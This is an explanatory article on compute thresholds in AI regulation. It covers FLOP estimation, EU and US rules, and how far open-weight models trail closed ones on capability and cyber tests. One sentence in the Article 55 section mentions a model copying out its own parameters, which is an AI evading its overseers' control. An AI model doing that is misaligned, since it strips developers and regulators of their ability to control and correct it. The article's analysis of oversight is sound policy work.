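# Open-weight catch-up and the case for regulating AI by training compute

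## What a compute threshold is and why regulators chose one

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which the law places extra duties on an AI model or its developer. The best-known one is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts its strictest duties on the developer, once training has taken more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by twenty-five zeros). A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, until President Trump revoked it. Lawmakers who set such thresholds assume that the amount of computation used to train a model is a usable sign of the harm it could do. This seemed fairly safe to assume while the most capable models were also the ones that had taken the most computation to train, but less so when developers give away models that come close to the best and took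 far less computation.

These models are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, a developer repeatedly runs text through it, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to make the error slightly smaller. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication in the format computers use for numbers with fractional parts.

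FLOP, which counts operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's rating would then be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor that can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, one chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the European threshold, so developers use thousands of them at once.

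An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, though the data and code behind it may stay private. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six "fully open" models, discloses the whole process from first training to deployment, and compares the largest with four others that are only open-weight. The difference matters little for a threshold because nobody can recall either kind of model once people have copies of the parameters, though full openness makes the compute easier to check. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, so the developer can monitor or restrict its use, or switch it off.

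The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the frontier more broadly, to include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under that definition, an open-weight model that trails by a few months is frontier AI, however little compute its training took.

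### Counting the operations

The standard estimate of training compute needs only two inputs:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers cut their text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter for every token. Working backwards from the error to a correction for each parameter takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the text, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25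 from a detailed count.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, makes a good worked example because its developers published both inputs. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, the model has 32 billion active parameters and the team trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure for Kimi K2 is a little under a third of the European threshold. It covers pre-training, the long first phase on general text, but not the later tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Even if that tuning took a fifth of all training compute, the share Erben and colleagues give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2's total would stay below 4 × 10^24 operations.

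The calculation counts only active parameters, which make up about 3% of Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion. The model is a mixture of experts, and nearly every layer contains 384 blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a routing component picks eight of them, and one additional shared expert handles every token. The 376 experts not picked do no arithmetic for that token, so they are not counted. K2-Horizon's largest model has the same kind of design, with 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters active. Putting all of Kimi K2's parameters into the formula would count operations that were almost all never performed, and would give 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly ten times the European threshold.

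In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) complained that the policies of the time did not specify how to treat mixture-of-experts models. She recommended counting the compute of every expert, since performance depends on all of them. The active-parameter formula already does this, because each expert processes a share of the tokens over the whole run and the formula counts those operations. But Hooker is right that performance depends on every expert. Experts that sit idle for one token are available for the next, so they improve the model without adding operations. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi team kept the number of active parameters fixed and found that adding experts lowered the loss (the model's prediction error). A model with 48 times as many experts as it used at once needed 1.69 times less compute to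 reach a given loss than one with eight times as many. A correct FLOP count can therefore make a newer design look weaker than it is.

The figure can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time, and the fraction of peak speed they actually achieved, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation they would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that large runs usually take. Across 23 models with enough published detail for both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is tolerable when the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but it is more of a problem for a developer whose model is close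 to one of them.

### Scaling laws

Counting compute is useful to a regulator only if compute correlates with what a model can do. The main reason to expect that it does is the scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute grows, provided that parameters and data grow with it. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models that clearly shows this trend. Lower loss, in turn, tended to come with better results on exams, coding problems and other practical tasks, though these improved less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that during the development of OpenAI's GPT-3, early models scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers still acted on the general trend, multiplying the training compute of notable models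 by four or five every year from 2010 to 2024. A regulator in those years could reasonably expect the biggest training runs to produce the most capable models, along with some abilities that were hard to predict.

### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest case for using training compute in law. They concede that compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, but argue that regulators have nothing better to use at the start.

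The better measures arrive late or are expensive. Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a serious test of dangerous capabilities takes expert staff and access to the model. Estimating risk directly is harder still. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judge such estimates highly unreliable, even though a safety rule should in principle be based on risk. Compute is a single number that developers can calculate cheaply. They also know it early, because they plan a training run before booking thousands of chips for months. Erben and colleagues think that one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins, a developer can be reasonably certain that it will cross a compute threshold. A regulator can then ask for precautions, such as protection against theft of the weights, while there is still time to put them in place.

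Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A company can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little of value. But if it cuts compute without changing its methods, it gets a worse model, so it matters little that the model escapes the rule. Better methods do lower the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress rather than evasion.

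In principle, outsiders can check the figure too, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long without having to see the customer's data or model design. But Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the legal authority to demand such records, and they expect thorough verification to need new laws or international agreements.

The last advantage is that a high threshold spares universities and start-ups, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they admit is optimistic. These estimates exclude the cost of staff and failed experiments.

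Heim and Koessler therefore conclude that a compute threshold should work as a first filter. Developers who cross it should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the test results should then determine which safeguards they must keep. Heim and Koessler think that the cruder a measure is, the lighter the duties it triggers directly should be. Other fields of law use thresholds in a similar way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. Brundage and colleagues say regulators like such proxies because they are easier to administer and explain, and because companies can predict which side of the threshold they will fall on.

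### Hooker's objection and the reply

Hooker, who headed the research lab Cohere For AI when the essay came out, thinks the link between compute and risk is too unstable to base thresholds on. She calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She first points to the number of small models that beat large ones. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. These comparisons are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because parameter count is only one factor in the compute formula, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. Still, the leaderboard trend fits her broader claim that better data and training techniques keep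 raising the performance developers get from a given amount of compute.

She also argues that the count stops too soon, because much of what makes a model useful or dangerous happens after training, when it reasons at length before answering, searches documents, or produces many attempts and keeps the best. She cites an estimate that some of these techniques yield gains equivalent to using 5 to 20 times more training compute, none of which counts toward a training threshold. The threshold doesn't account for safety work either. Two models with the same FLOP count fall on the same side of it even if only one developer trained its model to refuse dangerous requests.

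Then there is the choice of number. Researchers have established scaling laws for loss, often from fewer than a hundred models, while a regulator wants to know when a specific dangerous ability will appear. Hooker finds that nobody can predict this well, and that no government has explained why its line stands at 10^25 or 10^26 and not somewhere else. The US order's special threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10^23 operations, illustrates the problem. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without clearly presenting more risk than earlier ones. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on the essay, adds that the focus on thresholds could pull people who work on AI safety away from harms already occurring. (Cohere develops language models itself, so it has an interest in where the lines fall.)

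Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay faults the threshold for failing to measure risk, which should not be its job. They accept that compute is a bad measure of risk, but they see the threshold as a filter, which only has to separate a small group of models worth examining from the far larger number that almost certainly are not. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer runs some tests, shows the results and continues its work.

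This answers half of the objection well. A second stage of testing can clear harmless models above the threshold. But it does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, which go untested unless an official notices them some other way. Hooker warned that small, capable models would slip under a fixed threshold. The dispute therefore depends on how often models near the frontier can be trained with much less compute than the threshold.

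Heim and Koessler expected any such shift to come slowly, and thought techniques applied after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. A year later Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which says that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened and that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly. He and his co-authors admit that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the move of compute into post-training seen in DeepSeek-R1. They still recommend a compute threshold as the best proxy available before deployment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes falling compute requirements as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) keeps the threshold as a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but points out that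 no existing regime attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model uses when it runs.

### Three claims inside the case

The argument for a first filter bundles together three claims that can fail separately.

One assumption behind a compute threshold is that it identifies the most capable models. This holds only if ranking models by compute gives roughly the same order as ranking them by capability, at least near the top. Erben and colleagues would use a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Models like Kimi K2 make even that modest aim harder to achieve. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, where users vote on answers, with less than a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

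Another argument for a threshold is that it gives early warning. A regulator hears of a large training run before it is over. Dangerous abilities should also appear first in the largest models, so governments can study them and prepare defences before they spread. The news site Transformer makes this argument in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, on the grounds that the leading language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. A threshold could give this warning even if it missed every open-weight model that followed, provided the leading models still crossed it first. The value of the warning would then depend on how long open-weight models take to catch up, because that is the time available to act on it.

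The remaining claim is that the duties fall on a few rich companies that the law can reach because they have known data centres and products to sell. The cost of a training run of 10^26 operations supports this claim, but at Heim and Koessler's price per operation, the computing for Kimi K2's pre-training would cost only about $2 million, which many more organisations can afford. Even a developer who complies in full cannot control an open-weight model after release, because anyone with a copy can modify it and run it on their own machines.

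## What the EU and US thresholds require

The AI Act and the American laws differ in their compute thresholds, in which operations count towards them and in their requirements for open-weight models. The European scheme is more elaborate, with a low threshold for general-purpose models and a much higher one for systemic-risk models.

### The two European thresholds

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks. A small company may find it hard to tell whether its model fits that definition, so the European Commission, the EU's executive body, added a compute threshold. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or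 video. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 training operations, roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission compared this figure with eight small models, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute and fell below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters exceeded the threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion. The threshold is only an indicator. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a broadly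 capable model can be general-purpose with fewer than 10^23.

The developer of a general-purpose model (a "provider" in the Act) must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

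Article 51, the European Union's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* (2024), defines the stricter class. A model belongs to it if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can amend this threshold.

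The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The level required therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and the Commission confirms that it has no fixed level in mind, although the compute threshold is fixed at 10^25 operations. Unless the Commission adds other indicators, a developer has to notify it only because of a model's training compute, or after substantially modifying a model already classed as having high-impact capabilities. A developer that trains a frontier-level model with 5 × 10^24 operations does not have to notify the Commission.

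### Notification and rebuttal

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that its model will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start when the estimate is made. If it is below, the developer must keep counting compute during training and after release, since any further training it does counts toward the same model's total.

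Erben and colleagues estimated that developers know one to three weeks before a training run starts that it will cross the threshold. If so, a notice sent on the last permitted day would arrive between a week before the run starts and a week after, long before the model is finished.

The notice has to give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain the estimate. The European Commission tolerates an error of 30%, so a model slightly over the threshold can go unreported. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith might actually use 1.04 × 10^25 and see no reason to notify anyone.

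With the notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof and can submit benchmark results or scaling-law forecasts to show that the model will not match the most advanced ones. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The strict duties apply while the Commission decides, and end only when it tells the developer that it accepts the argument. If the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify the Commission again.

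The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. It holds that a model still poses risks after its developer has reduced them, and that safeguards only help the developer meet the duties that follow from classification. Hooker had criticized compute thresholds for ignoring safety work, which the Commission deliberately excludes here. This seems right for open-weight models in particular, because a user who can modify a model can also remove its safeguards.

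### The Article 55 duties and the powers behind them

Article 55 requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it behave dangerously), and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The Commission expects this work to continue for as long as the model is in use. The Commission counts both the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying out its own parameters as serious incidents.

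Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's safety chapter, as summarised by the law firm Steptoe, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risk, then sends a safety report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, before release. A company that does not sign the code must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

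These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, when the Commission also became able to designate models and rule on developers' rebuttals. It could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

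The AI Office quickly used the first of these powers, sending formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged.

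### What counts towards 10^25

The Act refers to "cumulative" compute but doesn't list everything that belongs in the total. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training and fine-tuning. A developer that starts from existing parameters or merges several models also has to count the compute used to produce those parameters or models.

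The rule also covers synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten for training must count the operations for all 100. This broad count applies only to the systemic-risk threshold. For models outside the systemic-risk class, developers count only the operations that directly update the parameters.

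Developers may leave out compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and research that only taught their staff how to train more efficiently. They may also leave out compute used for separate reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and for generating publicly accessible synthetic data. The most important exclusion for open-weight catch-up concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The developer does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher.

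A hypothetical case gives a sense of the amounts. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write a trillion tokens, keeps them private, and trains a new model with 32 billion active parameters on them. Generating text takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six:

Generating the data: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Training the new model: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

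The total is about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. It excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used to train the teacher. If the developer published the trillion tokens, the total would seem to exclude the first figure too, leaving less than a fiftieth of the threshold.

Excluding the teacher makes some sense, since otherwise even a tiny model distilled from a very large one would fall into the strictest class. But it lets a developer draw on the capabilities of a model above the threshold while its own count stays far below. The synthetic data rule is also hard to apply when the teacher is a closed model, because a developer who buys outputs from a competitor's service usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has and can only guess how many operations it used to generate each answer.

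The guidelines are easier to apply to the mixture-of-experts designs that worried Hooker. They give the formula of six times parameters times tokens only for dense models, in which every parameter handles every token. For other designs, a developer multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, so idle experts should add nothing to the total. Low-precision operations count as much as high-precision ones, although each takes fewer computing resources.

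### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies that download an open-weight model often train it further, and the Act does not specify when they become responsible for the result. The European Commission considers a company the developer of a new model if its changes significantly alter the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

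For Kimi K2, a third of the training compute is about 10^24 operations, which would cost about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. A company that used more compute than that to modify the model would take on the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, but only for its modification. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is presumed to be one too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

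The Commission chose a relative figure because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. For very large models, however, a third of the original compute can exceed the systemic-risk threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under this test, a company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve Meta's model without becoming responsible for the resulting model, but would have to notify the Commission if it used the same amount on a model of its own.

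Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could also arguably change its systemic risk significantly while using far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications reach the one-third threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts some open-weight developers from writing the ordinary technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative. All of them still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary of training data, because released parameters reveal little about the data used to train them.

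To qualify, a developer must release the model's parameters under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and must also publish information on its architecture, capabilities and limitations. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The developer may restrict uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided that the restrictions are proportionate and treat users alike.

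The developer also must not charge for the model. The European Commission counts it as charging if the developer gives academics free access but charges companies, or if it offers the model only on its own website with advertisements. The Commission allows optional paid support as long as the model works without it.

A model loses the exemption when it becomes a systemic-risk model. The Commission's reasons for the exemption are that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Neither reason has much to do with whether the model could cause large-scale harm, and publishing a model doesn't test its safety. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, early notice is especially important for models whose developers plan an open release, because compliance measures may be more difficult afterwards. For instance, protecting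 the parameters from theft is useful only until the developer publishes them.

Obligations therefore increase much more at 10^25 FLOP for an open-weight developer than for a closed one. Below that threshold, a developer with a qualifying licence must provide only a copyright policy and a data summary. Crossing it adds the full documentation and Article 55's requirements for testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. A model with Kimi K2's compute would fall below the threshold and have only the lighter obligations if the Commission accepted its licence.

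### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first American threshold. It used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a far smaller scale.

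Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, the security of the parameters and the results of red-team tests, in which staff or outsiders try to make a model do harm. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those clusters too. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about a month to reach 10^26 operations. Through these reports, the government could have learned of the hardware before anyone started a training run. The order did not exempt open-weight models, but it required no licence or approval, and it asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models separately.

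President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In May, his administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule with a compute threshold. The 10^26 figure remains in state law.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The governor of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces the statute. The statute defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained one, or has begun to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and most of the demanding duties apply to it.

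Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must disclose summaries of their risk assessments and report to the state, normally every three months, on risks from models they use internally. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025) puts the fines at $1 million per violation.

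SB 53 counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it lacks the Commission's one-third rule and express rule on synthetic data. It defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute, so a company that lightly modifies another firm's frontier model would probably not qualify.

Open-weight developers get no exemption from the main duties. The statute's definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others for copying and modification, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The cybersecurity part of the framework covers only "unreleased model weights", so unlike the EU rules, it doesn't require developers to protect weights that anyone can download. The legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic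 risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the official page on the review of these definitions, still gives the thresholds as 10^26 and $500 million. The first recommendations for updating the definitions are due by 1 January 2027.

New York's rules are now almost the same as California's, but the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 had a cost test instead of a revenue test. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a model needed both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. That version also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, so a cheap model distilled from an expensive one could have fallen under the law. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding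 that lawmakers would amend it, and the replacement became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new definition follows California's and drops the distillation clause, which was the provision best suited to addressing open-weight catch-up.

The final law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Large developers must also register with the state. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives 10 November as the registration portal's opening date. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

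When she signed the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul wrote that if an unaffiliated party had modified the model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). Open-weight developers in particular will face this problem. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

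The American training-compute thresholds are ten times as high as the European one. In both states, a developer with modest revenues is exempt from most of the duties even if its model exceeds the threshold. Kimi K2's training compute is at most about 4% of the American threshold.

| Instrument | Line | Who falls under it | Duty triggered | Open weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
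| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicator only) | Developers that place a model on the EU market | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Partial exemption for free, open licences | Duties apply; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable presumption) | Developers that place a model on the EU market | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | No exemption | Duties apply; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
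| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing such models; owners of large clusters | Reports on training plans, security and red-team tests | No exemption; separate study | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers | Transparency and incident reports; risk framework for large developers | No exemption; release counts as deployment | In force since January 2026 |
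| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers whose models have a link to New York | Transparency reports, 72-hour incident reports; registration and risk framework for large developers | Reports may note limited knowledge of modified models | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

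## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Kimi K2 stays below the thresholds for the strictest duties in both Europe and the United States. This matters to regulators only because models of that kind come close to the frontier. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones, although the lag is about eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. There is much less agreement on whether the lag is shrinking.

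Researchers have to estimate the lag from test scores. They choose the tests, combine the results, decide when two models are equally good, and pick the two dates to measure between. Any of these choices can change the estimate by a month or more.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark works well over several years, because early models fail almost everything on it and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, therefore fits a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks to give each AI model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first version of GPT-4 (March 2023) has an ECI of 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) has 158.

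The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines benchmarks in a similar way, and the appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the difficulty of the task. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On the scale in its charts, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

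Epoch uses these scores to measure the lag in time. For its May 2026 estimate, it took each day from 1 January to 28 May and identified the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far. It then found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The number of days between the two dates is the daily gap, and the lag is the average of the daily gaps.

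Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one when the closed model is "not significantly better." It tests this with a bootstrap, a standard method for estimating how much a result depends on the particular data used. Epoch draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, then refits the whole ECI. It repeats this many times. The open-weight model has caught up if it scores higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the refits, so 50 out of 1,000 would be enough. Epoch compares the two models within each refit because an unusual draw of benchmarks could raise or lower both scores together.

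The lag averaged four months under this rule. It would be six months if Epoch instead required the open-weight model's point estimate (its best-guess score) to be higher than the closed model's.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, helps explain the two extra months. Its ECI of 151.6 is above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so on 28 May the gap was at least 191 days, or a little over six months. Under the 5% rule, Kimi K2.6 counts as having caught up if it beats Gemini 3 Pro in just one refit out of twenty, and Epoch then measures the gap from a later date. Six months is arguably the better central estimate, since almost every doubtful case is decided in favour of the open-weight model under the 5% rule.

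An earlier Epoch AI estimate, published in October 2025, put the average gap since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, though the headline figure was three months. Epoch used a slightly different method for this estimate. It drew one line for the best closed score over time and another for the best open-weight score, then measured how far apart in time the lines were at each score. The gap varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4 (Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2's score of 125 as a match for GPT-4's 126). Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the American developer Anthropic, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

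The lag on this index probably stayed at roughly the same few months. Epoch describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one, but the half-month difference is well within the margin of error, and the method changed between the two estimates. Scores on the index also change over time. The original Kimi K2's ECI rose from 134.8 in October 2025, about 15 points below GPT-5, to 140.6 in May 2026, only nine points below, presumably because Epoch had refitted the index with more results.

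### Cybersecurity tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag with its own hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers the open-weight models DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June.

In the first part, AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do the easiest tasks, while the eight hardest require an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from February that were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

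The second part used simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack without help. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

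AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. This second problem seems less important for measuring a lag, since a real attack of this kind requires both hacking skill and the ability to follow a long plan.

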